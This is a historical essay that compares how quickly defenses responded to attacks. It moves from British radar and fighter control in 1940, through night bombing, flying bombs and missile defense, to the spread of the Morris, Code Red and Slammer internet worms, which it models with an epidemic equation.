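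In the first series of runs, the bombers flew a straight course from a known starting point at an agreed height, and the fighters intercepted them in 26 of 28 runs. When the bombers began changing course at will, the controllers had to redirect the fighters repeatedly, and sometimes the fighters missed the bombers altogether. The controllers improved with practice, and by April 1937 they had brought fighters to within three miles of the bomber in 17 of 20 trials, even though the bomber was changing height, speed and course.

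Those last trials were more realistic, but they used a looser test of success, since a pilot three miles away still had to find the bomber, though he had a good chance of doing so by day in clear air. There were only 20 trials, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 62 to 97 percent. Early in 1937, the old Westland Wallace biplanes standing in for bombers were too slow to test several simultaneous interceptions properly.

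Until April 1937 the experimenters had no radar, so the trials show what the organization could do by itself and are a good test of the claim that it mattered as much as the device. Given a steady supply of positions, controllers could put fighters close to a maneuvering bomber most of the time. But the experimenters knew where their bombers had started and could take bearings on friendly radios, which they could not expect with an enemy. The Air Ministry's history says that the experiments "developed the technique that won the Battle of Britain", though the technique would have been of little use over the sea without radar to supply the positions. In effect, the RAF had learned how to use radar warning before it had much of it, which probably saved a year or more when the stations opened.

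### Radar without the control system

By contrast, the American defenses of Hawaii in December 1941 had a good radar but no working organization behind it. *Radar Contact* (DeGering, 2018) traces how the US Army developed its own radar and the information centers meant to do the job of Britain's filter and operations rooms. At 7:02 on the morning of 7 December, two soldiers at the Opana station on Oahu picked up a large formation about 130 miles to the north. They telephoned the information center, but its plotters had just gone off duty, and no one there was assigned to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. The officer who took the call was still learning the work. He assumed the echo came from American bombers due from California and told the soldiers not to worry about it.

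Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor about 53 minutes after radar first detected them. No American fighter took off in that time, although the warning was more than two and a half times as long as Park had in Kent.

The United States was at peace that morning, and the army had its fighters on four hours' notice, so even a perfect report might have achieved little. Britain's system also failed badly at first. On 6 September 1939, three days after Britain declared war, fighters took off in response to a false alarm, controllers reported them as hostile, and Spitfires shot down two Hurricanes. By the summer of 1940 Fighter Command had had most of a year to correct such mistakes. Hawaii is strong evidence that early detection is worth little by itself, but it cannot show how much of Britain's success came from the system's design and how much from practice under attack. Germany also had working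 radar when the war began, but no comparable daylight campaign tested its defenses in 1940.

### Interceptions and losses in 1940

Wood's *The Dowding System* describes Fighter Command's task as stopping daylight raids or making them too costly to continue. Only the second aim was realistic. On 6 September 1940, Park's group sent up 18 squadrons on one occasion and 17 on another, and only seven engaged the enemy each time. Park complained the next day that his fighters had caught most of the bomber formations only after they had dropped their bombs.

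Those figures show that about 40 percent of British squadrons found a target. They are not comparable with the interception rates from the exercises of 1927–31, because one squadron can intercept a raid that five others miss. Even so, 40 percent was low for a system with radar, and Park blamed part of the problem on his own staff. When his headquarters ordered a squadron to 16,000 feet, the sector controller would add one or two thousand feet for safety, and the squadron would add two thousand more, hoping to have no German fighters above it. The British fighters then fought the escorts while the bombers flew past below 15,000 feet, often unescorted.

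Disputes between commanders also wasted fighters. No. 12 Group, Park's neighbor to the north, disliked guarding his airfields while his pilots fought the main battle. Twice in August its squadrons did not patrol where he had asked, and German bombers hit the airfields heavily both times. Later, the group sent large formations south on its own initiative. Their Pipsqueak signals were on frequencies that Park's stations could not necessarily track, and observers sometimes reported the formations as German.

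The defenders did much better on 15 September, when the Germans attacked London in large numbers. The RAF claimed 185 German aircraft that day, but German records examined after the war show a loss of 56. Over the whole battle, from 10 July to the end of October, the British claimed about 2,700 aircraft, while German records show 1,733 lost. German airmen overclaimed even more, reporting over 3,000 victories against a loss of about 915 RAF fighters. (Other counts differ by a hundred or so, depending on the dates and on whether they include aircraft wrecked on landing.) Several pilots firing at the same bomber could each honestly claim it, and pilots fighting over the sea or above cloud could not inspect the wreck.

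According to recorded losses, the Germans lost nearly two aircraft for every British fighter lost, though anti-aircraft guns shot down some of the German aircraft. Fighter Command's own losses were also heavy. *Backs to the Wall*, a study of the battle's data, quotes a 1952 warning from the command's research branch that fighter losses in any future Battle of Britain would probably be "very severe", so the defenders would need large reserves from the start.

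### What radar did not do

Radar could not have stopped the German bombers if Fighter Command had still been flying biplanes. The Fury biplane's top speed was a little over 200 miles an hour, so even a perfectly directed Fury would have had trouble catching a cruising Heinkel from behind. The Hurricane and the Spitfire could both exceed 300. The Observer Corps was just as important. Dowding wrote that without it the RAF would rarely have intercepted anything inland.

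The short range of Germany's best fighter also helped the defence a good deal. The Messerschmitt 109 had only enough fuel for a short time over London. In one of the raids of 15 September, according to Alfred Price's account published by the RAF Museum, a headwind slowed the bombers so much that their escorts had gone home before the bombing run began. On 15 August, bombers from Norway and Denmark had attacked northern England, which was beyond the Messerschmitt 109's range. Their losses were so heavy that their air fleet never again attacked Britain in strength by day.

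That raid was close to the battle Dowding had expected. At the start of the war German fighters could not reach England, and he had "good hopes" of defeating unescorted bombers with very small losses. The fall of France brought the escorts within range and made his task much harder. It is impossible to say precisely how much each factor contributed, because they depended on one another. Radar gave fast fighters enough time to reach the bombers, and the escorts' short range determined how many bombers faced those fighters alone.

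German commanders' decisions also helped the defenders. Park's sector operations rooms were on airfields within easy reach of the enemy and had no protection against bombs. On 7 September the Germans switched their attacks from those airfields to London. Cox thinks this change and Hermann Göring's order that the escorts stay close to the bombers made Park's tactical problems far simpler. Park could fight farther back, which gave his squadrons more time to climb and join up.

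By October the Germans had moved most of their bombers to night attacks. The fighters and fighter-bombers that still came by day were very hard to intercept, but they carried too few bombs and dropped them too inaccurately to do serious damage to important targets.

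## Night bombers, flying bombs and rockets

The system that beat German bombers by day in September 1940 could do little against them at night. On 7 September the Germans began bombing London at night, and they later extended the campaign to other cities and continued it until May 1941. By 13 November they had flown more than 12,000 night sorties (flights by individual aircraft). The defenders claimed 81 aircraft, only eight of them shot down by fighters, according to *The Blitz*, a chapter of the RAF's official history. Even allowing for losses the defenders missed, the Germans lost aircraft on less than one percent of sorties, and their factories were building about 300 new bombers a month.

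### Why the daytime system failed in the dark

At night, the observers who followed raids inland had to track them by sound. A bomber flying 300 miles an hour at 20,000 feet traveled a mile and a half before its sound reached the ground. By the time a shell could burst at that height, the bomber was five or six miles farther on. Searchlight crews also relied on sound. Their lights were of little use above 12,000 feet, so the Germans flew higher.

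Fighter pilots needed much more exact directions at night than by day. In the Biggin Hill trials, controllers had succeeded if they brought a fighter within three miles of a bomber, but at night a pilot might not see the bomber until it was a few hundred yards away.

On 14 November about 450 bombers attacked Coventry. British intelligence had known for days that heavy raids on industrial cities were coming, and Fighter Command flew about 125 sorties that night. Its crews saw seven enemy aircraft, fired at two and shot down none, as Collier records in *The Night Offensive Against British Industry and Communications*, a chapter of his official history.

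Less conventional methods also failed. On 11 January 1941 the RAF released 1,252 balloons carrying explosive charges into the path of a raid. About 60 bombers flew through the area, apparently unharmed.

### Radar in the fighter and over the land

The best hope was a radar set small enough for a fighter to carry. Sholto Douglas, who replaced Dowding as head of Fighter Command in November 1940, explains in *Air Operations by Fighter Command* (1948) that the set's range could not exceed the fighter's height above the ground, up to a maximum of about three and a half miles. Someone on the ground therefore had to guide the fighter to within about three miles of the bomber, at roughly the same height, before the fighter's crew could begin to search.

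New inland radar stations made this possible. Their screens showed the bomber and the fighter together, so a controller could radio directions to the pilot to bring him within perhaps a thousand yards of the bomber. The radar operator in the fighter then guided the pilot until he could see it. The RAF called this ground-controlled interception. The first station opened in October 1940, and the first mobile one was in place at Sopley by 1 January 1941, according to the RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1941*. By the end of April there were eleven.

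The table combines fighter crews' claims with figures from *Analysis of British Night-Fighter Effort*, an appendix to Collier's history. The twin-engined fighters carried radar, while the pilots of single-engined fighters had to search by eye.

| 1941 | Twin-engined sorties | Radar detections | Combats after a radar detection | Single-engined sorties | Single-engined combats | Bombers claimed by all fighters |
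|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 84 | 44 | 2 | 402 | 9 | 3 |
| February | 147 | 25 | 4 | 421 | 9 | 4 |
| March | 270 | 95 | 21 | 735 | 25 | 22 |
| April | 342 | 117 | 50 | 842 | 39 | 48 |
| May | 643 | 204 | 74 | 1,345 | 116 | 96 |

The main improvement was in turning radar detections into combats, while the number of detections per sortie did not rise steadily. In January about one detection in 20 led to a combat, and in May more than one in three did. Better aircraft probably explain much of this change. The Blenheims that first carried radar were slower than some of the bombers they chased, but by March five of the six radar squadrons had changed to the much faster Beaufighter. Crews had also had a winter's practice.

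Moonlight contributed a good deal to May's total. Fighter Command claimed 90 aircraft in the first ten nights, which were fine and moonlit, according to *New Zealanders with the Royal Air Force*, part of New Zealand's official history. In such conditions, pilots of single-engined fighters could find bombers without radar.

The claims were also too high. In April the British claimed to have destroyed nearly 90 bombers at night, but the Germans lost 75 over or near Britain by day and night combined. On 10 May, when the Germans flew more than 500 sorties against London, the defenders claimed 28 aircraft but the Germans lost eight.

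Claims of German aircraft destroyed in May came to about 3.5 percent of sorties. A crew facing that risk on every flight would have about a one-in-three chance of surviving 30 flights. At the 0.5 percent rate Douglas gives for the previous autumn, the chance would be about 86 percent. The true loss rate for May was probably between 0.5 and 3.5 percent.

### Misleading the bombers

In the meantime the British had more success misdirecting the bombers. German crews found cities at night by flying along a radio beam until a second beam crossed it near the target. On 21 June 1940, well before the main raids began, a British aircraft detected one of these beams passing over Derby, where Rolls-Royce made aircraft engines. The RAF first jammed the signals with equipment adapted from hospital diathermy machines, which heat the body with radio waves. It then developed ways to retransmit the signals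 so that the beam seemed wider or the crossing point closer.

By November German pilots distrusted the beams, and their air force turned to more complicated systems that only specialist units could use. These units dropped incendiary bombs to mark the target for the other bombers. The British responded by lighting decoy fires in open country, and 16 of the 17 they lit in March 1941 drew some bombs. On the night of 8 May crews sent to Derby bombed Nottingham by mistake, and others sent to Nottingham bombed fields east of the city.

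Douglas thought that until March these radio measures reduced the effect of the raids as much as any other part of the defense. The interception rate doesn't include their effect, so it understates how well the winter defense worked. But deception did not protect Coventry, because the moon was bright enough for crews to see the city.

### Why the night raids stopped

In April 1941 Germany moved about 150 bombers to support its campaign in the Balkans, and in May it withdrew more for the invasion of Russia. The remaining crews flew more often, perhaps to hide the move. The heavy raids stopped after mid-May.

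Douglas accepts that the attack on Russia was the main reason, but he was confident that his fighters would soon have made raids on that scale impossible. Collier judges the contest less favourably, regarding it "at best as a drawn battle, at worst as a victory for the enemy", though he adds that the bombing failed to halt British production or break morale.

The figures support Collier's view of the defense. Even if every British claim for May had been correct, German losses would have been less than half of what factories could replace in a month. Hundreds of bombers came on some nights, but each of the 13 ground stations operating in May could handle only one or two interceptions at a time, so the controllers could have guided fighters toward at most 26 bombers at once.

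Later events give Douglas's prediction some support. On 1 November 1941 the defenders claimed six of about 50 aircraft that attacked Merseyside, a rate no bomber force could sustain for long. Early in 1944 the Germans sent their fastest bombers in a new series of night raids. Roderic Hill, who by then commanded Britain's air defenses, reports in *Air Operations by Air Defence of Great Britain and Fighter Command* (1948) that the Germans lost a higher proportion of their bombers than the British were losing over Germany. These raids were easier to defend against than those of 1941 because they were smaller and the German crews were less capable. Britain's defenses caught up with night bombers at some point between the spring of 1941 and early 1944, but German withdrawals had already ended most of the harm.

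### Chaff over Hamburg

Germany defended itself at night in a similar way. One ground radar followed a bomber, another followed a fighter, and a controller steered the fighter to the bomber. By 1942, British scientists had found that strips of paper coated with aluminum foil, later called chaff, were a cheap way to confuse these radars. Commanders waited more than a year to use them, partly because the Germans could copy the idea.

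On the night of 24 July 1943 the RAF sent 791 bombers to Hamburg, which dropped bundles of foil strips on the way. Each strip was about 27 centimeters long, half the wavelength of the main German radar for guiding fighters and guns. Metal of that length reflects the radar's signal strongly, so a cloud of strips looked like a bomber, and the screens filled with false echoes. The RAF lost 12 aircraft, or 1.5 percent, compared with about 6 percent in earlier raids on Hamburg.

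The Germans recovered by no longer trying to track individual bombers. They sent single-seat fighters to hunt by eye over the burning target, and broadcast the general position of the bomber stream so that radar-equipped fighters could fly into it and search for bombers on their own. That autumn they also began fitting fighters with a radar that the short strips barely affected, because its wavelength was more than three meters.

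On 30 March 1944 the RAF lost 95 of the 795 bombers it sent to Nuremberg, about 12 percent. Moonlight and a long straight route helped the German fighters that night, so chaff might have protected the bombers better in other conditions. But the large advantage chaff gave the bombers in the raids on Hamburg had lasted eight months at most.

### Flying bombs

On 13 June 1944 Germany began firing the V-1, a small pilotless jet aircraft carrying a little under a ton of explosive, at London. It crossed the English coast at about 340 miles an hour and reached about 400 over London, so only the newest fighters could catch it. Hill's mechanics removed armor and paint from some of these fighters, polished their surfaces and modified their engines, which together added up to 30 miles an hour. Even so, a pilot waiting over land usually had five minutes to find a V-1 and shoot it down before it reached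 the guns.

V-1s were hard for gunners to hit, even though they could not dodge, because they flew at 2,000 to 3,000 feet. That was too high for light guns and too low for the mobile heavy guns, whose crews could not turn them fast enough. Hill had warned about this range of heights beforehand, but the Air Ministry expected the bombs to fly at 6,000 feet or more. His gunners and pilots also got in each other's way, and by July he had noticed growing distrust between them.

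On 13 July one of Hill's staff officers, Air Commodore G. H. Ambler, proposed moving all the guns from the hills south of London to the coast. Hill agreed that afternoon without asking his superiors, who later reprimanded him. The move involved 23,000 men and women, and the heavy guns were in action on the coast by dawn on 17 July.

On the coast, nearby hills no longer cluttered the gunners' radar screens, and most of the bombs they hit fell into the sea. The gunners could also use proximity fuzes, which were too dangerous over inhabited land. These fuzes contain a small radio that sets off the shell when it passes close to its target, so gunners don't have to work out beforehand when it should burst.

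Two other American devices came into use at about the same time. The SCR-584 radar could follow a target automatically, and an electrical predictor used the radar's readings to calculate where the bomb would be when a shell arrived, and so where to point the gun. A bomb flying straight at 350 miles an hour covers about half a mile in five seconds, and a machine could allow for that movement much faster than people setting dials by hand.

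The results took a few weeks to appear:

| Period in 1944 | Flying bombs reaching London |
|---|---|
| 12 June to 15 July | 1,270 of 2,934 reported (43 percent) |
| First six days after the guns moved | 204 of 473 reported (43 percent) |
| Second week after the move | a little over a quarter of those reported |
| Last three weeks of the main attack | about one in seven of those launched |
| 28 August | 4 of 97 reported (4 percent) |

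The one-in-seven figure includes bombs that crashed soon after launch. About four in five of the bombs launched came within the defenders' reach, so closer to 18 percent of reported bombs got to London in those weeks.

The change is clearer when broken down by type of weapon. These percentages are shares of all the bombs the defenders reported, based on the counts in *The Flying-Bomb Offensive*, another appendix to Collier's history.

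| Period | Reported | Destroyed by fighters | Destroyed by guns | Destroyed by all means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June–15 July 1944 | 2,934 | 32% | 9% | 42% |
| 16 July–5 September 1944 | 3,791 | 22% | 32% | 59% |
| 16 September 1944–14 January 1945 | 638 | 11% | 52% | 63% |
| 3–29 March 1945 | 125 | 3% | 70% | 73% |

The gunners improved partly because they had more guns. Hill had 363 heavy guns in action on 28 June and about 800 by the middle of August. The number of guns cannot be the whole explanation, because the gunners' share kept rising in October, even though only 498 heavy guns covered the new eastern approaches. But far fewer bombs were coming by then, so each was easier to deal with. Nobody can say how much the new site, radar, predictors and fuzes each contributed, because they all arrived within weeks of one another.

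Hill claims "almost complete ascendancy" over the V-1 by the end of August, and the figures for London support his claim. The V-1's advantage over the defense lasted about eleven weeks, far less than that of the night bombers. The defenders had prepared a plan months earlier, and the new weapon flew a straight course toward one city. Allied armies, rather than the guns, ended the main attack by capturing the launching areas in northern France at the start of September.

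Bombing the launching sites had achieved much less. In the eight days from 19 June, the American Eighth Air Force flew 2,149 heavy-bomber sorties and dropped 5,524 tons of bombs on V-weapon sites, according to the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. That was several times the weight of explosive in the flying bombs launched in the same period. The Germans said after the war that the raids on the launching sites then in use had made little difference.

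The Germans next launched flying bombs from aircraft over the North Sea, so that the bombs could approach from directions where there were no guns. On Christmas Eve about 50 aircraft launched bombs toward Manchester from off the coast near Hull. Thirty bombs came within range of the reporting system and all of them crossed the coast, but only one reached Manchester. Hill thought similar attacks at other points on the coast would have had some success before he could move his guns. But the launching unit was running short of fuel and stopped in January.

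### The V-2 rocket

Early in September 1944 the British Chiefs of Staff concluded that German rockets no longer threatened London, because Allied troops were overrunning the Pas de Calais. Hill's intelligence officers pointed out that a rocket with a range of 200 miles could still reach London from western Holland. The first two V-2s landed in and near the city on 8 September.

A V-2 was about 45 feet long, weighed nearly 14 tons at launch and carried about a ton of explosive. It came down faster than sound, and nobody in the war intercepted one after launch. At best, the government could have used radar to warn the public a minute or two ahead that a rocket would probably land somewhere in southern or eastern England. The War Cabinet decided not to give warnings because there would have been many false alarms and some rockets would have landed without warning.

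That left attacks on the launching crews, who were very hard to find. They needed only a slab of concrete, a portable stand and about two hours to prepare a rocket. British analysts examined nearly 100,000 photographs of western Holland without finding a firing point. Hill's pilots flew about 1,000 sorties over the area in the first ten days and may once have blown up a rocket on its stand. According to the New Zealand official history, earlier Allied bombing had delayed the V-2's development by about two months.

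Movements on the ground had more effect. When Allied airborne troops landed around Arnhem on 17 September, the German command ordered the rocket crews east, and no rockets fell on London for two weeks. The crews fired at Norwich, which was within range of their new positions. About 36 rockets fell on land or near the shore, but none hit the city. The crews then returned to The Hague, and by mid-November about six rockets a day were reaching Britain. The attacks ended in late March 1945, when the Allied advance threatened to cut off the German forces in Holland.

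More than a thousand V-2s fell on Britain in those months. The attacks remained bearable because the rocket was inaccurate and its warhead was no larger than many ordinary bombs. Hill judged a V-2 not significantly more destructive than a flying bomb. Only 13 of the first 26 he counted landed in the London region.

### Missiles with nuclear warheads

After the war the United States and the Soviet Union developed much larger rockets from the same technology, and by the end of the 1950s both had intercontinental missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead to the other country in about half an hour. A defense against these had to meet a far higher standard than one against flying bombs. On 28 August 1944, one of Hill's best days, his forces brought down 90 of 97 flying bombs and four reached London, where four nuclear warheads would have caused one of the worst disasters in the city's history.

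Governments have relied mainly on deterrence, rather than defense, against nuclear missiles. Each side keeps enough missiles safe from a first strike to destroy the other in return, so neither has reason to attack first. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defenses, partly because a defense that seemed to work would have encouraged the other side to build more missiles. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. No country has fired a nuclear missile at another, though nobody can prove that deterrence is the reason.

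At the start of 2025 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against intercontinental missiles. They are meant to stop a small attack from a country such as North Korea, and have hit their targets in a little over half of tests. If each has a 55 percent chance of success and the chances are independent, four interceptors would stop a warhead about 96 percent of the time. The chances are unlikely to be independent, because a decoy that fools one interceptor may well fool all four. At four per warhead, the 44 interceptors would be enough for eleven warheads, and Russia has more than a thousand ready for use.

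In 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much larger system, later named Golden Dome, which is to include interceptors in orbit. Defenses against shorter-range missiles have a better record. In June 2025 Israel and its allies intercepted most of the several hundred ballistic missiles Iran fired at Israel. Those missiles carried conventional explosives, and the ones that got through still killed people and destroyed buildings.

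## How internet worms outran human response

Like fast bombers, worms could succeed before defenders had organized a response. In 1988 a worm disrupted most of the major research centers in the United States overnight. By 2003 a worm could reach most of the computers vulnerable to it worldwide in about ten minutes.

### The Morris worm

The internet of 1988 linked about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities, government laboratories and companies that did research. Nobody was in charge of the whole network, and each site looked after its own security, according to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989). (GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, carries out investigations for the US Congress.)

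On the evening of 2 November Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that could infect two common types of machine running versions of Unix. It got in through flaws in standard software and by guessing passwords. On each infected machine it looked for the names of other computers that the machine communicated with, then tried to infect those. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, pieces together a timetable from emails and other reports. The worm had reached MIT by about 6 p.m. Eastern time, Stanford by 9 p.m., and Berkeley, Princeton, Maryland and Utah before midnight.

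The worm was supposed to check whether a copy of itself was already running on a machine. One copy in seven skipped the check, and the check often failed anyway, so copies piled up until the machines could do nothing else. One computer in Utah soon had about 100 programs waiting to run, when a machine of its kind normally had fewer than ten. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) argues that this mistake was critical to the worm's eventual failure, because the overload made people notice it.

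Programmers at Berkeley spotted the worm soon after 10 p.m. and understood two of its methods before midnight, but they had trouble telling anyone else. At 3:34 a.m. Andy Sudduth of Harvard, whom Morris had telephoned, anonymously posted a warning with brief instructions for stopping the worm. The networks were so overloaded that the warning took well over 24 hours to get through. Keith Bostic of Berkeley sent out the first patch at 5:54 a.m. At Purdue University, the machines were too busy for Spafford to read his mail at 7:30. He assumed a familiar hardware fault had returned and asked for a restart. He found Bostic's message at 8:18 and forwarded it to more than 30 other administrators, but his own warning did not reach the University of Maryland until 9 that night.

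The first patch was also incomplete. That afternoon, staff at Purdue found that the worm had reinfected machines they had patched, because it had another way in. People at Berkeley and MIT had known for more than 12 hours that the patch was not enough, but had not publicized it. Bostic's next patches were corrupted in transit, and he posted the final set at 5:20 p.m. on 4 November.

Many administrators made the delays worse by shutting down email as soon as they learned that the worm was using it. Eichin and Rochlis call this a serious mistake. The shutdowns held up some critical messages by as much as 20 hours and didn't protect the machines, since the worm could still reach them by other routes.

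Most sites were clear of the worm after two days, according to GAO, and traffic was nearly back to normal by 8 November. That was quick for volunteers who had no plan and a failing network to work over. They could shorten the disruption, but they were too late to prevent most of the infections, because thousands of machines were already infected by the early morning of 3 November, around the time the first patch went out.

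The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines rests on weak evidence. People took an estimate made at MIT, that the worm had infected 10 percent of the machines there, and applied that percentage to all 60,000 computers on the internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network thought that 1,000 to 3,000 was closer. GAO wrote only that the worm had "reportedly" infected "up to" 6,000. Nobody had reason to think MIT was typical, because the worm could infect only certain machines and some sites had many more of them than others. According to Spafford's timetable, the worm infected between a third and a half of about 120 machines at one research institute in California, but at the University of Pennsylvania it made 210 attempts in 12 hours and none could have succeeded.

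Few worms followed for more than a decade. One appeared on a NASA research network in 1989, and two others attacked Linux and name-server software early in 2001, but none spread widely.

### Code Red

In June 2001 the security company eEye published a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. A worm exploiting the flaw appeared on 12 July. The eEye staff who analyzed it overnight named it Code Red after the soft drink they were drinking. It spread slowly at first because its author had mistakenly made every copy work through the same list of addresses, so new copies mostly tried machines that earlier ones had already tried.

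On 19 July, at about 10:00 UTC, a corrected version of the worm began choosing addresses at random. *Code-Red* (2002), by Moore, Shannon and Brown, found that it infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, and more than 2,000 a minute at its peak. At midnight UTC it stopped spreading, because its author had programmed it to switch to flooding the White House website with traffic. Restarting a computer removed the worm, but so many infected machines were searching for new targets that some computers were reinfected while their owners were installing the patch.

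Few of the victims seem to have been professionally run servers. Moore and colleagues used the names of the infected machines in August to identify 21 percent as home or small-business connections and only about 1 percent as web, mail or name servers, but they could not classify the rest. The number of active infections also rose at about 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening, which suggests that many were office computers. Their users probably did not know that they were running a web server, so they would not have realized that a warning to web server operators applied to them.

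### Detecting worms with unused addresses

The count for Code Red is much better than the one for the Morris worm because researchers could measure it with what is now called a network telescope, a block of internet addresses that no computer uses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send anything there, so most of what arrives comes from faults, attacks or programs searching for victims. A worm that picks addresses at random will hit the block in proportion to the block's size.

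The main telescope for Code Red covered one address in every 256 on the internet. A machine trying 11 random addresses a second, the rate that Moore and colleagues observed, would hit it about every 23 seconds, so the researchers could usually tell within a minute or two when a machine had begun to spread the worm. They could also find where the first version had probably started. That version tried addresses from a fixed list, and only 23 of them were inside the telescope. The first three machines to try those addresses were not on the list themselves, so no other copy of the worm could have infected them. Somebody had probably broken into the three machines and planted the worm there. They were in Cambridge, Massachusetts; Atlanta; and the Chinese city of Foshan.

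A telescope can also be used to estimate total traffic. The one used to measure Slammer was much smaller, covering one address in 16,384. If about 3,400 of the worm's messages arrived there in a second, the worm was sending about 55 million a second across the internet.

Counting infected machines is harder. In the first half of August, Moore and colleagues saw Code Red coming from two million addresses, but from no more than 143,000 in any ten-minute period. Internet providers often give customers a new address each time they connect, so one infected machine could be counted many times. Several machines can also share one address, which lowers the count. Moore and colleagues concluded that address counts are unreliable over periods longer than a day, so the July figure of 359,000 is fairly safe, but the August figure of two million can't be taken as the number of infected computers.

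The worm could also interfere with the measurements. At 16:30 UTC on 19 July, close to the peak, someone installed a filter on a campus router to reduce the congestion Code Red was causing. The filter blocked traffic to the main telescope, so the researchers had to use less detailed backup records for the rest of the day.

### The epidemic equation

A worm that chooses addresses at random spreads like an infection in a population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If *i* is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, then

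di/dt = b·i·(1 − i)

The left side is the rate at which that share grows. On the right, *b* is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds in a given time, such as an hour. Multiplying by *i* accounts for all the infected machines searching, and multiplying by (1 − i) removes the attempts wasted on machines that already have the worm.

At first *i* is tiny, so (1 − *i*) is almost 1 and the number of infected machines grows exponentially, doubling every ln 2 / *b*, or about 0.69 / *b*. Growth slows once the worm has infected about half of the vulnerable machines, because from then on more than half of the vulnerable machines it finds are already infected. The graph of *i* over time is S-shaped.

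The size of *b* depends on how fast each infected machine searches and how common its targets are:

b = r × N / 2³²

Here *r* is the number of addresses a machine tries per second, *N* is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2³² (about 4.3 billion) is the number of internet addresses then possible. If 359,000 machines were vulnerable, about one random attempt in 12,000 would reach one of them.

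Staniford, Paxson and Weaver fitted the equation to Code Red attack traffic at one organization in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002) and got a *b* of 1.8 per hour. Moore and colleagues fitted their own count reasonably well with 1.6. Weaver, Staniford and colleagues' slides, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, give a search rate of six addresses a second, which also produces a *b* of 1.8. The telescope recorded 11 a second, which would produce 3.3, too fast for either curve. Perhaps many machines searched more slowly than the ones that were easiest to measure.

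The table shows what the equation implies for Code Red and Slammer. For Slammer, the lower value of *b* comes from the worm's average search rate and the 75,000 machines that researchers counted, and the higher value is the researchers' own estimate.

| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses tried per second by one machine | 6 to 11 | about 4,000 |
| Machines infected | 359,000 | at least 75,000 |
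| *b* | 1.6 to 1.8 per hour | 4 to 7 per minute |
| Doubling time (ln 2 / b) | 23 to 26 minutes | 6 to 10 seconds |
| Doublings from one machine to the total | about 18 | about 16 |
| Time for that many doublings | 7 to 8 hours | 1½ to 3 minutes |

The published doubling times are longer for Code Red and within the range for Slammer. Moore and colleagues give 37 minutes for Code Red, at which 18 doublings would take about 11 hours. But with a *b* of 1.6 per hour, the number of infected machines grows 2.7 times in 37 minutes, so calling this the doubling time is probably a slip. Their 8.5 seconds for Slammer is likewise the time for 2.7-fold growth at their estimate of seven infections a minute. At 8.5 seconds, 16 doublings take a little under two and a half minutes. Correcting these figures doesn't change the comparison much, since Slammer is well over a hundred times faster either way.

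Unlimited doubling is only an approximation, because the last machines take longer to find. On the curve that Moore and colleagues fitted to Code Red, half of the machines were infected at 16:00 UTC, and the share would not have reached 95 percent until almost two hours later. Extending the curve back to 10:00, when they noticed the new version, gives about 24 infected machines, which agrees well with what they saw.

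The equation did less well when Code Red began spreading again on 1 August. Staniford and colleagues found that *b* had fallen to about 0.7, which implies that the number of vulnerable machines was less than 40 percent of July's. Yet Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses by midnight, more than three-quarters of the July total. Some of those machines may have been on for only part of the day, which the equation does not account for. The equation also does not describe the Morris worm, which followed connections between computers instead of guessing addresses.

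### A prediction and its confirmation

In August 2002 Staniford and colleagues warned that much faster worms were possible. They described one kind that could infect most vulnerable machines in a few minutes to an hour, and another that could do it in tens of seconds, too fast for people to intervene. In one of their simulations, a worm took roughly 15 minutes to spread through 300,000 vulnerable machines. They wanted governments to set up a center for worms and viruses modeled on the agencies that track human diseases.

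Slammer appeared less than six months later, late on a Friday night in the United States. It tried random addresses, as Code Red had, and used none of the 2002 paper's special techniques for finding victims.

Slammer spread faster than Code Red because it did not have to wait for replies. A machine infected with Code Red had to contact an address and get an answer before it could send the worm, and most addresses never answered. Slammer fit into a single 404-byte message that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. That was about 280 a second over a one-megabit line and 28,000 over a hundred-megabit line. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the fastest machine observed sent 26,000 a second.

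The same property soon held the worm back. After about three minutes it peaked at 55 million attempts a second. If 75,000 machines had each kept up the early average of 4,000, the total would have been 300 million. But a newly infected machine often shared its internet connection with others that had already filled it, so another infection at the same site added few attempts. Some network equipment also crashed under the load. Slammer's curve follows the epidemic equation closely at first and then abruptly levels out.

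This explains why the worm took up to ten minutes to make most of its infections, when the doubling time suggested less than three. The slowdown still did little to protect anyone, because at 55 million attempts a second the worm would try each address once every 78 seconds on average and cover 90 percent of all addresses in about three minutes.

A few infected machines could cut off everyone at a site by filling its outgoing connection. In Bellevue, Washington, the emergency call center's data-entry terminals failed. The large networks connecting internet providers mostly kept working.

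Weaver and colleagues estimated that defenders had "30 seconds to 1 minute to do something", whereas Park had 20 minutes' warning in 1940 and knew what kind of attack to expect. With a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, a worm that started on one machine would have infected only about 12 after 30 seconds and about 130 after a minute. Defenders would have had to notice those few machines among all the internet's traffic, work out what they were doing and block them worldwide within that minute.

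Administrators responded quickly by ordinary standards. Many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, and Weaver and colleagues date the substantial response to two or three hours after the start. The blocks relieved the congestion but prevented almost no infections, because the worm had reached nearly every vulnerable machine long before the first block. Moore and colleagues point out that a worm that stopped searching after ten minutes might have taken hours or days to identify, and could have stayed hidden on many of those machines for later use. No one ever found Slammer's author or the first machine it infected.

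Slammer's speed also put less popular software at risk. Before Slammer, attackers had little reason to write a worm for a program that ran on fewer than 20,000 machines, since a worm searching at random would take too long to find them. By the researchers' estimate, a worm as fast as Slammer could infect all 20,000 in under an hour.

### How fast an automatic defense would have to be

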